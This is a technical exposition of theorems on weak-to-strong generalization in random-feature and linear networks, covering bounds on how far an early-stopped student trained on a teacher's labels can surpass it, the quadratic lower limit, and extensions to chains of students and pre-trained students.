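T must again lie between 1/λ_K and 1/λ_{S+1}, and the bound shows how far it should be from each end. Fix the fraction δ that may remain unlearned in the slowest target direction. This sets T = (1/λ_K) log(1/δ), and the bound becomes

L_ST ≤ (1 − κ_S) L_TE + κ_S (λ_{S+1}/λ_K)² (log(1/δ))² L_TE + δ/(2 − δ).

Shrinking δ lengthens training only logarithmically. Cutting it by a factor of ten adds 2.3/λ_K to the stopping time. The ratio of the eigenvalues matters much more, because it is squared.

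The last term does not scale with L_TE, so a better teacher requires longer training. The bound shows a gain only if this term is smaller than κ_S L_TE, which requires λ_K T to exceed roughly log(1/(2κ_S L_TE)). But λ_{S+1}T must also stay below 1. With κ_S close to 1, λ_K must therefore be more than about 8.5 times λ_{S+1} for a teacher with error 0.0001, and more than about 18 times for a teacher with error 0.00000001. Getting close to the full benefit requires an even larger ratio.

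For ReLU units in ten dimensions and a linear target, K is 11, because the fast directions are the constant and the ten linear functions. With S = K, the stopping time must be between 400 and about 7,200. At T = 2000, the bound allows the student to retain about 8% of the teacher's squared error in the slow directions (the true figure in the quadratic ones was 6%) and adds a penalty of about 0.003 for the unlearned part of the target. That penalty matters little if the teacher's error is 0.2, but if the teacher's error is 0.002, the penalty alone exceeds it and the bound cannot show that the student improves on the teacher.

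If there is no eigenvalue gap just after the target directions, the theorem shows no gain with S = K, because λ_{S+1}T is well above 1 by the time the student has learned the target. Choosing a larger S can help. Suppose the worked example had ten extra directions with eigenvalue 0.5, in which the target is zero. Their eigenvalue is half that of the signal, so early stopping cannot separate them from it, and with S = 1 the theorem shows no gain at any T. With S = 11, the extra directions count as middle directions, and the next eigenvalue is 0.001. κ_S falls from 0.90 to about 0.8, because the teacher's units must now be able to build functions in the weaker directions too, but the theorem still guarantees a student error of about a fifth of the teacher's.

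Even where κ_S equals the true share, q can only fall as S grows, because the student may copy all of the teacher's error in each direction that moves from the slow group to the middle group. If the eigenvalues decline smoothly, with no clear drop, every S leaves either a short window or a good deal of error in the middle directions.

Oliveira and Paquette calculate the student's error instead of bounding it, and find a window with the same two ends for ReLU networks. The window starts when the student has learned the target and ends when the student reaches the eigenvalues at the edge of the teacher's capacity, where most of the teacher's error is.

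### How tight the bound is in the worked example

The worked example has λ_K = 1, λ_{S+1} = 0.001, κ_S = 0.90 and L_TE = 0.10, with S = K = 1. Allowing one ten-thousandth of the signal to remain unlearned gives T = log(10,000), or about 9.2. The three terms of the bound are then

0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.0092² × 0.10 + 0.00005 = 0.01 + 0.000008 + 0.00005,

or about 0.0101. The exact solution gives 0.0100 at the same time. The table compares the two at other stopping times.

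| Stopping time T | Bound on L_ST | Exact L_ST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 9.2 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.0109 | 0.0108 |
| 1000 | 0.100 | 0.046 |
| 5000 | 2.26 | 0.099 |

From T = 7 to T = 100, the bound is within 3% of the student's actual error. Before T = 7 it is too high, because the penalty is set for the worst possible teacher, which has half the signal, whereas this teacher has nine tenths. The bound first drops below the teacher's error at about T = 1.8, and the student's actual error does so at about T = 1.4.

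The bound fails at long times because it replaces 1 − e^(−λT) with λT, which grows without limit. Keeping the exact factor for λ_{S+1} would give a bound suited to long training, and the same proof would work. At T = 1000 this bound would be 0.046, the same as the exact error.

The bound also becomes less accurate as the eigenvalues get closer together. The theorem allows any student kernel, so we can keep the same teacher, with κ_S = 0.90 and error 0.10, and change only how fast the student learns the slow directions.

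| Slow eigenvalue λ_{S+1} | Best T for the bound | Lowest bound | Student's lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12.3 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 8.1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.100 |

With a tenfold gap, the theorem still guarantees that the student's error is at most about a third of the teacher's. With no gap, the lowest bound is three times the teacher's error, and the student gains nothing over the teacher. The two-input example has a gap of only 4 and a worse teacher, with error 0.20. Its lowest bound is 0.145, near T = 2.4, and the true minimum error is 0.102.

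## Proven gains in linear and ReLU networks

The general bound becomes a rate once we know how κ_S depends on the teacher's width. The teachers in the examples so far were simple enough to calculate κ_S directly, but this is impractical with many random units and thousands of eigendirections. When the teacher is wide, however, κ_S varies little from one random draw to the next, and Medvedev and colleagues prove that it is close to 1 with high probability. The student's error therefore falls faster than the teacher's as the teacher gets wider.

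### Why κ_S is close to 1 for random units

Since κ_S = 1/(1 + τ_S), we need to show that the contamination ratio τ_S is small. Over random draws of a unit, its coefficient in an eigendirection with eigenvalue λ has mean square λ, and its coefficients in different eigendirections are uncorrelated. These two facts determine the typical size of two matrices.

The first is the Gram matrix G of the fast directions. Its entry for directions j and l is the sum, over the teacher's m units, of the product of each unit's coefficients in j and l. On average, G is diagonal with entries mλ_j, so its smallest eigenvalue should be about mλ_S. The teacher can produce a fast function with mean square 1 using output weights whose squares add up to at most 1 divided by this eigenvalue, or about 1/(mλ_S).

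The second matrix, C, contains the same sums for pairs of one fast and one slow direction. These cross terms average to zero, so the contributions of different units mostly cancel. The entry for fast direction j and slow direction l has mean square mλ_jλ_l, so its typical size grows only like √m, while the diagonal of G grows like m. If P is the sum of the fast eigenvalues and Q the sum of the slow ones, the squared entries of C sum to about mPQ.

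When the teacher builds a fast function with coefficients v, the slow part that comes with it has coefficients CG⁻¹v. Its mean square is therefore at most the squared size of C divided by the square of G's smallest eigenvalue:

τ_S ≲ mPQ/(mλ_S)² = PQ/(λ_S² m).

The worked example has 1000 units and one signal direction, with P = 1, Q = 111 and λ_S = 1. The estimate is 0.111, which agrees with the direct calculation.

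So far these are averages, and a theorem has to hold for the units a teacher actually draws. Concentration inequalities supply the missing step. They limit the probability that a sum of many independent random terms lands far from its mean. In the version of the ReLU bound that Oliveira and Paquette write out with its constants, the safety margin is a factor of 4 log² m, so that

1 − κ_S ≤ τ_S ≤ 4PQ log² m/(λ_S² m).

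The bound fails with probability at most 2/m + N e^(−cm/N), where m is the number of units in the teacher, N is the number of harmonics of the target's degree, and c is a constant. The second term is negligible when m is much larger than N.

### Linear networks

The cleanest result is for linear units. The inputs have k coordinates with variance 1 and d − k coordinates with variance (d − k)^(−2/3), and the target is a linear function of the first k. The teacher has m = (d − k)^(2/3) units, and d must exceed k + Ck³ for some absolute constant C. Medvedev and colleagues prove that if the student trains for a time of order log m, then with probability at least 0.99

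L_ST ≤ Õ(k L_TE²).

The tilde means that the bound leaves out powers of logarithms. For fixed k, the student's error is of the order of the square of the teacher's, which is a quadratic improvement.

The odd-looking exponents are easier to follow in terms of m. Each slow coordinate has variance 1/m, and there are m^(3/2) of them, so their variances add up to √m. For k = 1, a typical unit therefore has √m times as much noise as signal. The teacher still does well because it has m units to combine. In the worked example, 1000 units with total noise variance 111 gave an error of 111/(1000 + 111). Here the same formula gives

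L_TE ≈ √m/(m + √m) = 1/(√m + 1),

or about m^(−1/2).

For the student, we need the three terms of the general bound with S = k. The fast eigenvalues add up to P = k, the slow ones add up to Q = √m, and λ_S = 1, so τ_S is about k/√m. With T = log m:

- the part of the teacher's error that the student may keep is about (k/√m) × (1/√m) = k/m,
- the slowly learned mistakes contribute about (log m/m)² × m^(−1/2), which is far smaller,
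- the unlearned part of the target contributes about 1/(2m).

The total is about (k + ½)/m, and L_TE² is about 1/m. The condition on d makes m larger than a constant times k², which keeps k/√m small.

The factor k seems to come from the method of proof. The estimate of τ_S sums the contamination over all the fast directions, but τ_S depends only on the worst one. With Gaussian weights, the contamination is about 1/√m in every fast direction once m is much larger than k, so the true error should be close to L_TE² for larger k too.

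For k = 1, the exact solution gives these approximate errors at T = log m:

| Teacher's units m | Input dimension d | Teacher's error L_TE | Student's error L_ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,001 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,001 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Each row is a different learning problem. The number of noisy coordinates grows with the teacher, and their variance shrinks, so the eigenvalue gap widens from 100 to a million. If d stayed fixed while the teacher grew, the teacher would eventually have d units and fit the target exactly, leaving nothing for the student to improve. The theorem describes a family of tasks built to have a large gap, with the target entirely on the favourable, high-variance side of it. Medvedev and colleagues call the input distribution "specific but simple", and they also prove a linear bound that covers any set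 of input variances.

The teacher's error goes to zero in this family, so one might suspect that a quadratic improvement requires a nearly perfect teacher. Another of their linear theorems rules this out. It keeps the teacher's error above a constant as the networks grow and still guarantees that

L_ST ≤ 100 L_TE².

This can happen with one signal direction, where the teacher's error is Q/(m + Q). The error stays the same if the total noise variance Q grows in proportion to the number of units m. In the worked example, doubling the number of units to 2000 and the total noise variance to 222 would keep the teacher's error at 0.10. The student can still filter out the noise as long as it is spread over enough directions with small eigenvalues.

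Because of the constant 100, this bound is smaller than L_TE only when L_TE is below 0.01. For a teacher with error 0.001, the theorem guarantees a student error of at most 0.0001, a tenfold improvement. For a teacher with error 0.10, it allows a student error of 1, no better than predicting zero, although the student in the worked example reaches 0.010. The PGR need not approach 1 in this setting either, because for a fixed L_TE the guarantee stays at 1 − 100 L_TE.

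### ReLU networks

For ReLU units on the sphere, the target is an even polynomial of degree at most k, with k even, or a linear function plus such a polynomial. The teacher must have at least of the order of d^(2k) units. Medvedev and colleagues prove that, for a stopping time of order log m and with probability at least 1 − 3/m,

L_ST ≤ O_{d,k}( (log² m + log² L_TE)/√m ) × L_TE.

The subscript on the O means the hidden constant may depend on d and k. Up to logarithmic factors, the ratio L_ST/L_TE falls like 1/√m, so the PGR tends to 1 as the teacher gets wider. Only the teacher's width changes here, whereas in the linear family the task changes too.

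The restriction on the target is unavoidable, because no sum of ReLUs contains a harmonic of odd degree 3 or higher. If a cubic harmonic made up 5% of the target's mean square, both the teacher's and the student's error would be at least 0.05, so the ratio of the two errors could never go to zero.

Keeping the task fixed also changes the proof. If we again put the boundary between fast and slow directions just above the target's degree, the part of the teacher's error that the student may keep falls like 1/m relative to L_TE. But the slowly learned mistakes contribute (λ_{S+1}T)² L_TE, which grows slightly relative to L_TE because T has to grow like log m while λ_{S+1} does not depend on m.

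The proof therefore moves the boundary to higher degrees as the teacher gets wider. The degrees between the target and the boundary become middle directions. A higher boundary makes λ_{S+1} smaller, which helps, but it also makes λ_S smaller, which increases τ_S. Let δ stand for the eigenvalue near the boundary, and ignore constants, logarithms and the difference between λ_S and λ_{S+1}. The bound is then roughly

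L_ST/L_TE ≲ 1/(δ² m) + δ².

The two terms are equal when δ² = 1/√m, and both are then 1/√m, which gives the theorem's rate. At this boundary the teacher has far more units than fast directions. The eigenvalues sum to only 1/(2d), so the number of them as large as m^(−1/4) is at most of the order of m^(1/4).

The term log² L_TE comes from the stopping time, which must be longer for a better teacher. It would substantially weaken the rate only if the teacher's error were exponentially small in some power of m. That cannot happen for a quadratic or higher-degree target. A sum of m ReLU units is linear on each of at most about m^(d−1) pieces of the sphere, so its error on such a target cannot fall faster than some power of 1/m.

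### From the rate to the exponent 1.49

The ReLU theorem relates the student's error to the teacher's error, L_TE, through the width m. To express the student's error as a power of L_TE, we need to know how L_TE depends on m. If L_TE fell like 1/m², then 1/√m would equal L_TE^(1/4) and the student's error would be of order L_TE^1.25. If L_TE fell like 1/m, the exponent would be 1.5. The same factor of 1/√m therefore gives a smaller exponent when the teacher improves faster with width.

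The teacher's error falls at least about as fast as 1/m. This follows from the previous section's inequality L_TE ≤ 1 − κ_S, with the boundary just above the target's degree. But for the exponent, we need a guarantee that L_TE does not fall much faster than 1/m.

For this one step, Medvedev and colleagues assume Gaussian universality. This is the assumption that the errors stay the same if we replace the random features by Gaussian ones with the same covariance. In effect, it treats the ReLU network as a linear network with infinitely many input coordinates, whose variances are the ReLU kernel's eigenvalues. For d > 200 they then obtain

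L_TE ≥ constant × m^(−1.02).

Hence 1/m is at most a constant times L_TE^(1/1.02), and

1/√m ≤ constant × L_TE^(0.5/1.02) = constant × L_TE^0.49.

Multiplying by the remaining factor of L_TE gives L_ST ≤ Õ(L_TE^1.49).

The threshold of 200 is arbitrary. The exponent 1.02 is (d + 2)/(d − 2) at d = 200, and it comes from how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decline. In higher dimensions this fraction approaches 1, so the student's exponent approaches 1.5. In lower dimensions the eigenvalues decline faster and the result is weaker. The same calculation gives a student exponent of about 1.44 for d = 32 and 1.33 for d = 10.

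Researchers have checked Gaussian universality numerically in several settings, but the ReLU theorem does not prove it for these networks. The exponent 1.49 therefore depends on assuming universality. The bound on the ratio L_ST/L_TE does not need this assumption and applies to the random ReLU teacher itself.

Medvedev and colleagues expect that the exponent can be improved, and their simulations show a larger one. A random-matrix calculation by Oliveira and Paquette, which relies on Gaussian universality throughout, gives 2 for single-harmonic targets. The proven exponent is smaller than in the linear case because the proof raises the boundary. For the linear family, the eigenvalue gap is wide enough that the boundary can stay at the target, and the student need keep only a fraction of about L_TE of the teacher's error.

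### How wide the teacher has to be

The requirement that m be of order d^(2k) is demanding. For a quadratic target in 32 dimensions, d^(2k) is 32⁴, or about a million, and the theorem does not specify the constant in front of it. With the explicit version of the bound, we can calculate a number from the eigenvalues for d = 32, shown here with the share of a unit's mean square that each degree accounts for.

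| Degree | Number of harmonics | Eigenvalue | Share of a unit's mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/198 | 32% |
| 1 | 32 | 1/4,096 | 50% |
| 2 | 527 | about 1/216,000 | 16% |
| 4 | 51,832 | about 1/264,000,000 | 1.3% |
| 6 and higher | infinitely many | smaller still | 0.8% |

With the boundary just above degree 2, the fast eigenvalues sum to P = 0.0153 and the slow ones to Q = 0.00032. The bound on τ_S is then about 900,000 × log² m/m. It falls below 1 only when m exceeds about 350 million, so for smaller m the theorem cannot show that the student improves on the teacher. To guarantee that the student at least halves the teacher's error, m must exceed roughly 750 million.

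A teacher can represent quadratic functions with far fewer than 350 million units. There are only 560 harmonics of degrees 0, 1 and 2, so 560 random units satisfy the full-rank condition. The gap comes largely from how the proof estimates τ_S. The estimate includes a safety margin of 4 log² m, which is about 1,500 at a width of 350 million. It also combines the largest possible cross terms with the smallest possible eigenvalue of G, even though they belong to different directions. The large cross terms involve the constant and linear functions, which the teacher can build with small output weights. Only the quadratic functions need large weights, and their cross terms are small.

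We can see how much the proof overestimates the slow part by following a single quadratic direction. By the same averages as before, building this direction brings in a slow part of mean square Q/(λ_S m), or about 70/m. The proof's estimate is PQ/(λ_S² m), or about 225,000/m. The estimate is larger by a factor of P/λ_S, which grows like d^k. The same factor of d^k separates the proved threshold of d^(2k) from the threshold of d^k that Oliveira and Paquette find with random-matrix methods.

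For a linear target in 32 dimensions, the explicit bound becomes useful at about 400,000 units. In simulations by Medvedev and colleagues for such a target, students beat teachers with at most 256 units, so the widths the bound requires do not predict where gains begin.

The rate 1/√m also describes only extremely wide teachers. Oliveira and Paquette calculate that, for a quadratic target with the student stopped once it has learned degree 2, the best boundary stays just above degree 2 until m reaches about d^12, which is around 10^18 units for d = 32. Below this width, the guaranteed ratio L_ST/L_TE first falls like 1/m, up to logarithms, then levels off at a few thousandths, where the degree-4 mistakes that the student has begun to copy become the larger term. Raising the boundary lowers the bound further only beyond 10^18 units. For any teacher that one could build, the guaranteed gain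 therefore comes mostly from the eigenvalue gap between degrees 2 and 4, much as it comes from the eigenvalue gap in the linear family.

### Other activations

The ReLU result is a special case of a bound that Medvedev and colleagues prove for any bounded activation. ReLU is bounded here because inputs and hidden weights lie on the unit sphere, so a unit never receives a value above 1. The general bound has the same three terms but uses the eigenvalues of the chosen activation instead of ReLU's.

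The activation therefore determines which targets the bound covers. The hyperbolic tangent is an odd function, so its kernel has nonzero eigenvalues only for odd degrees. A student with tanh units can improve on its teacher for linear and cubic targets, but neither network can learn a quadratic one. The logistic sigmoid's kernel also has a nonzero eigenvalue for degree zero, the constant function. As Oliveira and Paquette note, giving the sigmoid units a generic bias (a constant added before the activation) makes the eigenvalues nonzero for every degree, which removes the restriction to even or odd polynomials.

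## The proven limit on how far a student can surpass its teacher

None of the guarantees so far goes beyond a quadratic improvement. Medvedev and colleagues prove that no guarantee in this setting could. Every student obeys

L_ST ≥ (√(1 + 3L_TE) − √(1 − L_TE))²/4 ≥ ¾ L_TE².

The inequality holds for every target, every stopping time and every draw of the hidden units, whatever the eigenvalues. The quadratic rate for linear networks is therefore the best possible, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For ReLU networks, a gap remains between the exponent 1.49 and the limit of 2.

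The proof uses very little about random-feature networks. It relies only on one property of how the teacher and student learn, which Medvedev and colleagues call shrinkage optimality.

### Shrinkage optimality

A predictor is shrinkage-optimal if scaling it down towards zero cannot make it fit its own training labels better. Let f be the predictor and g the function that supplies its labels. The condition is that, for every α between 0 and 1,

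average of (f(x) − g(x))² ≤ average of (αf(x) − g(x))².

The labels g are the target f* for the teacher and the teacher's predictions for the student. As a function of α, the right-hand side is a parabola, so we only have to check that it does not start to fall as α drops below 1. That gives an equivalent condition without α:

average of f(x)(g(x) − f(x)) ≥ 0.

In words, whatever part of the labels the predictor has missed must not point against the predictor itself.

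The teacher meets this condition because its output weights are the best possible, including in their overall scale. By the exact solution for the student, in a direction where the teacher's coefficient is a, the student has learned (1 − η)a at time T, with η = e^(−λT), and has ηa left to learn. The average above is the sum of η(1 − η)a² over all directions. No term is negative, so the student is shrinkage-optimal at every stopping time, including when training never stops.

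Early stopping makes a student too small rather than too large, which is why the condition is so easy to meet. The same is true of many other training rules. Ridge regression qualifies, and so does any convex penalty that is smallest at zero, because scaling a predictor down never increases such a penalty. If it also improved the fit, training would have done it already. Minimising the error over a convex set of functions qualifies too, provided the set contains the zero function. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.)

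### The proof

In the proof, we treat functions as points and measure the distance between two functions by the root mean square of their difference. The target is at distance 1 from the zero function, the teacher's distance from the target is √L_TE, and the student's is √L_ST.

Shrinkage optimality means that the lines from the teacher to zero and to the target meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The teacher therefore lies in the ball whose diameter runs from zero to the target. Similarly, the student lies in the ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher. How far the student can surpass the teacher depends on how close this smaller ball can come to the target.

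A least-squares teacher lies on the surface of its ball, where the angle is exactly 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, its squared distance from zero is 1 − L_TE. The student's ball has its centre halfway between zero and the teacher, and its radius is √(1 − L_TE)/2. To get from the centre to the target, go to the teacher and then turn through a right angle. The squared distance is

(1 − L_TE)/4 + L_TE = (1 + 3L_TE)/4.

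The student can be closer to the target than the centre is by at most the radius. Its distance from the target is therefore at least

√(1 + 3L_TE)/2 − √(1 − L_TE)/2,

and squaring this gives the theorem.

A teacher that is only shrinkage-optimal, such as one that stopped training early, can lie inside its ball instead of on the surface. It is then closer to zero than a teacher on the surface with the same error. This makes the student's ball smaller and moves that ball further from the target, so the bound still holds.

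The simpler bound ¾L_TE² equals the exact bound when L_TE = 2/3, where both are 1/3, so no constant larger than ¾ would work for every teacher. It is slightly loose for good teachers, since the exact bound approaches L_TE² as the teacher's error goes to zero. Oliveira and Paquette obtain a corresponding bound with the constant 1 for their random-matrix formulas.

### What the limit rules out

| Teacher's error L_TE | Student's error is at least | Share of the teacher's error removed is at most |
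|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.646 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.191 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.0092 | 91% |

If the student could reach zero error with true labels, the last column also gives the highest possible PGR. The student in the worked example falls in the last row, and its error of 0.0100 is within a tenth of the limit.

The top row shows why a barely useful teacher cannot produce a good student here. A least-squares fit with little useful information minimizes its error by staying near zero, so a teacher with error 0.9 makes small predictions. Their root mean square is at most √0.1, about 0.32, compared with 1 for the target. The student starts at zero and trains on these small labels, so its predictions are no larger. Even with exactly the right shape, they would be much too small to match the target.

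This differs from boosting, a classical method that combines many predictors, each slightly better than chance, into an accurate one. Boosting repeatedly uses the true labels to find where the current combination is wrong, whereas the student is trained without any true labels.

Even a student with the best possible feature, a single hidden unit that computes the target itself, does not escape this limit. Its output weight starts at zero and should reach 1, but the student learns the weight from the teacher's labels. The least-squares weight for those labels is the average of f_teacher(x)f*(x), which equals 1 − L_TE, so the student is left with an error of exactly L_TE². In the worked example, it would learn a weight of 0.90 and end with an error of 0.01, the same as the wide student with random features.

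The perfect feature does not give the lowest possible student error. For a teacher with error 0.5, it gives a student error of 0.25, while a single feature tilted about 13 degrees from the target towards the teacher's function gives 0.191, which is exactly the limit. The tilted feature picks up more of the teacher's prediction, so the student's prediction is larger, and this reduces the error by more than the slightly wrong direction adds. Finding the right tilt would require knowing the target, but the example shows that the theorem cannot be improved without further assumptions.

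The same reasoning covers pre-trained features. The limit already fully accounts for any information pre-training gives the student about which directions matter. As long as the output weights start at zero, the size of the student's predictions still comes from the teacher.

### Chains of students

A series of students might surpass the teacher by more than a single student can. The teacher trains the first student, that student trains the next, and so on, with true labels used only to train the teacher.

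The proof above does not extend to a chain of students, because later students need not be shrinkage-optimal with respect to the original labels. A counterexample uses three functions in a plane, written as pairs of coefficients. A first student with the single feature (1, 1) learns from the labels (1, 0) and ends at (0.5, 0.5). A second student with the single feature (0, 1) learns from the first and ends at (0, 0.5). Each student is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the labels it learned from. But the second student is uncorrelated with the original labels, so shrinking it to zero would bring it closer to them.

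What does pass along the chain is size. A shrinkage-optimal predictor never has a larger mean square than its labels, so no student in the chain can have a larger mean square than the teacher, which is at most 1 − L_TE. The target has mean square 1. A function of size √(1 − L_TE) or less is at least 1 − √(1 − L_TE) away from it, so every student in the chain obeys

L_ST ≥ (1 − √(1 − L_TE))² ≥ ¼ L_TE².

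For teacher errors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the student's error is at least 0.468, 0.086 and 0.0026, respectively. This limit is weaker than the one for a single student, but it is still quadratic in the teacher's error and holds for any number of students with any features and stopping times.

A chain of students can reach an error below the limit for a single student. Suppose the teacher's error is 0.5, which puts its function at 45 degrees to the target. Suppose also that each student has a single feature, and that these features turn in equal steps from the teacher's direction to the target's. Each student's function shrinks slightly with its turn, and it shrinks much less when the turn is smaller.

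| Students in the chain | Error of the last student |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| infinitely many | 0.086 |

A chain of two students beats 0.191, the best any single student can do, and an infinite chain reaches the chain limit exactly. As before, choosing these features requires knowing the target.

Wide random-feature students do not have this freedom, because they all share the same kernel and eigendirections. In each eigendirection, a student multiplies the previous student's coefficient by 1 − e^(−λT), where T is its own stopping time. The signal therefore never grows along the chain, but the filter gets sharper, which helps when the eigenvalue gap is narrow. In the two-input example, where the gap is only 4, the best single student has an error of 0.102. Two students with equal, well-chosen stopping times reach about 0.078, and ten reach about 0.046. No such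 chain can reduce the error below 0.04, which comes from the signal that the teacher lost.

These chains also need longer training at each stage. If ten students each stopped at t = 3, the best time for a single student, the last would have learned only 60% of the teacher's signal, and its error would be 0.27, worse than the teacher's 0.20. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, found the same pattern for models trained repeatedly, with a penalty on size, on the predictions of an identical model. Each round restricts the solution to fewer basis functions, so a few rounds can reduce overfitting, but more lead to underfitting.

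Chains of language models can keep improving. *Trust Functions* (2026) starts from Qwen3-0.6B and trains successively larger students, up to Qwen3-14B, on strategy games, using only the weak labels that a filter marks as trustworthy. The last student scored 48.2, compared with 39.1 without the filter, and beat a student trained on true labels with the same budget. This does not conflict with the theorem, because the students are pre-trained models of increasing size and the filter changes which labels each one learns from.

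### The limit comes from the pull towards zero

In the worked example, almost all of the student's remaining error comes from its signal coefficient, which is 0.90 instead of 1. Multiplying its predictions by 1/0.9 would cut its error from 0.0100 to about 0.000014, far below the supposed minimum of 0.0092.

The limit does not apply to the rescaled student because it is no longer shrinkage-optimal. Rescaling raises its disagreement with the teacher's labels from 0.088 to 0.098, so a training rule that starts at zero and moves towards those labels would never produce it.

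Someone who knew that the teacher was a least-squares fit and that the target lay in a single direction could work out the correction without any true labels. The teacher's predictions have a mean square of 0.90 and the student's have 0.81, and in this example their ratio is exactly the factor by which the signal is too small. The theorem therefore limits a class of training rules, but not what one could infer from the teacher's labels.

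The choice of squared error matters for the same reason. When the teacher with error 0.9 trains the student with the perfect feature, the student predicts 0.1 times the target everywhere, so its error is 0.81. Yet every prediction has the right sign, and the predictions rank the inputs correctly. If the task were to answer yes or no according to the sign, this student would make no mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured their language models by accuracy, so the percentages in the table do not apply to their results.

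The teacher must satisfy the condition too, and a teacher that has overfitted a finite sample may not. Suppose its prediction is the target plus an uncorrelated spurious part with mean square 0.3. Its error is 0.3, but scaling down its predictions would reduce that to 0.23, so it is not shrinkage-optimal. A student that filtered out the whole spurious part would have zero error, which is below the formula's minimum of 0.073.

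*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* contains such cases. The teacher learns from a finite number of noisy labels, and with too little regularisation its error need not shrink as the sample grows. A well-regularised student can still improve at the fastest rate that any method could guarantee for such targets. However, the best rate is the same for students and teachers, so the student makes up for the teacher's poor tuning but cannot improve on the rate of a teacher with the right regularisation.

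### Students restricted to a convex class

The other well-known general theorem about weak-to-strong gains guarantees a minimum gain instead of a maximum. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a student that picks, from a convex class of functions, the one closest to the teacher's labels. They call the remaining disagreement the misfit. If the class contains the target, then

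L_ST ≤ L_TE − misfit.

The proof again uses the Pythagorean theorem. The student is the point of a convex set nearest to the teacher, and the target is also in the set, so the lines from the student to the teacher and to the target meet at a right angle or wider. The squared distance from teacher to target is therefore at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to target. Intuitively, the student could have represented the target, so whatever it cannot copy from the teacher must be error.

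For the infinitely wide student, the guaranteed gain is zero, because full training leaves no misfit. The theorem is useful when the student cannot represent part of the teacher's function. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit.

Medvedev and colleagues' limit may also apply, depending on whether the class contains the zero function. If it does, the class also contains all scaled-down copies of the student, so the student is shrinkage-optimal. This holds in the most common case, a new linear output layer on top of pre-trained features. If the teacher is shrinkage-optimal as well, then by the two theorems the gain is at least the misfit and, for a teacher error of 0.5, at most 0.31. The misfit therefore cannot exceed 0.31 either.

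A student whose function class excludes zero can do much better. In the two-input example, the target is x₁ and the teacher predicts 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂. Suppose the student can choose only functions x₁ + wx₂ with w between 0 and 0.1. It picks w = 0.1, the closest it can get to the teacher, and its error is 0.0025. The limit for a teacher with error 0.20 is 0.034. However, the restriction already supplies most of the answer, because every allowed function is close to the target.

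*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the misfit guarantee to other measures of error, including the cross-entropy used in classification. When the student's class is not convex, it allows weighted averages of several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. The paper does not prove a matching limit on the gain for classification.

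### Students with a pre-trained output layer

The exception that matters most in practice is fine-tuning. Large models usually start from pre-trained weights throughout, so the student's first predictions are not zero. If the student starts with coefficient b₀ in some direction, the exact solution becomes

b(t) = a + (b₀ − a)e^(−λt).

The student's coefficient still moves towards the teacher's coefficient a, but it can now start above or below a. Suppose the student in the worked example starts with a signal coefficient of 1.5 and no spurious part. Its initial error is 0.25, much higher than the teacher's 0.10. As the coefficient falls towards 0.90, it passes through the correct value of 1 at about t = 1.8, when the student's error is below a millionth. Stopping there would take luck or some true labels, but because such a stopping time exists, no bound in terms of L_TE alone can hold for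 such students.

Medvedev and colleagues point out the simplest case, in which the pre-trained model already outperforms its teacher at the task. They distinguish a student that prefers certain directions from one that prefers a particular function, and the limit applies only to the first kind. A student whose penalty keeps it near its pre-trained weights, instead of near zero, is of the second kind.

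Two recent theorems about pre-trained students show that escaping the limit is easier than proving a large gain. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student with one hidden unit, whose input weights form a vector of length 1. The student is given the shape of the target function and has to learn its direction. A student that starts from a random direction makes almost no progress when the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension d, even with true labels. The paper models pre-training as finding the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this direction is close enough to the true one, the student starts inside a region around the target where the average gradient moves it toward the target.

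After T steps, their bound on the student's expected squared distance from the true direction is, apart from a term that vanishes in high dimension,

(1 − δμ/d)^T D₀ + (1 − (1 − δμ/d)^T) D_∞, with D_∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ².

D₀ is the squared distance from the edge of the region to the target, δ sets the step size, μ is the curvature of the error near the target, G measures the randomness of the gradients, and φ is the bias from the teacher's mistakes. The bound falls from D₀ towards D_∞ and then levels off. Smaller steps reduce the first part of D_∞, but only a better teacher reduces the second.

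This floor is too high for the bound to show that the student beats a teacher inside the region. Training on the teacher's labels converges to the teacher's own direction. If that direction lies inside the region, its squared distance from the target is at most φ²/μ² by the same inequalities, and the floor is at least twice that. The bound does show that the student beats a teacher outside the region, but in that case the student was already closer to the target than the teacher before it saw any of the teacher's labels, so the guaranteed advantage comes from its pre-trained start.

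The experiments are more favourable than the bound. In simulations, students with a good start quickly passed their teacher and levelled off, then their error slowly drifted back towards the teacher's. Yao and colleagues also tested 154 training checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, using one-billion-parameter models as teachers and preference tasks about helpfulness and harmlessness. Students built on the earliest checkpoints failed to beat their teachers. Students built on later checkpoints did beat them, but after that point accuracy fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint without improving further. These students had a new linear output layer on frozen features, so pre-training could help only through the features. Yao and colleagues claim that pre-training is necessary for gains in language models, but accept that models such as random-feature networks can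 gain without it.

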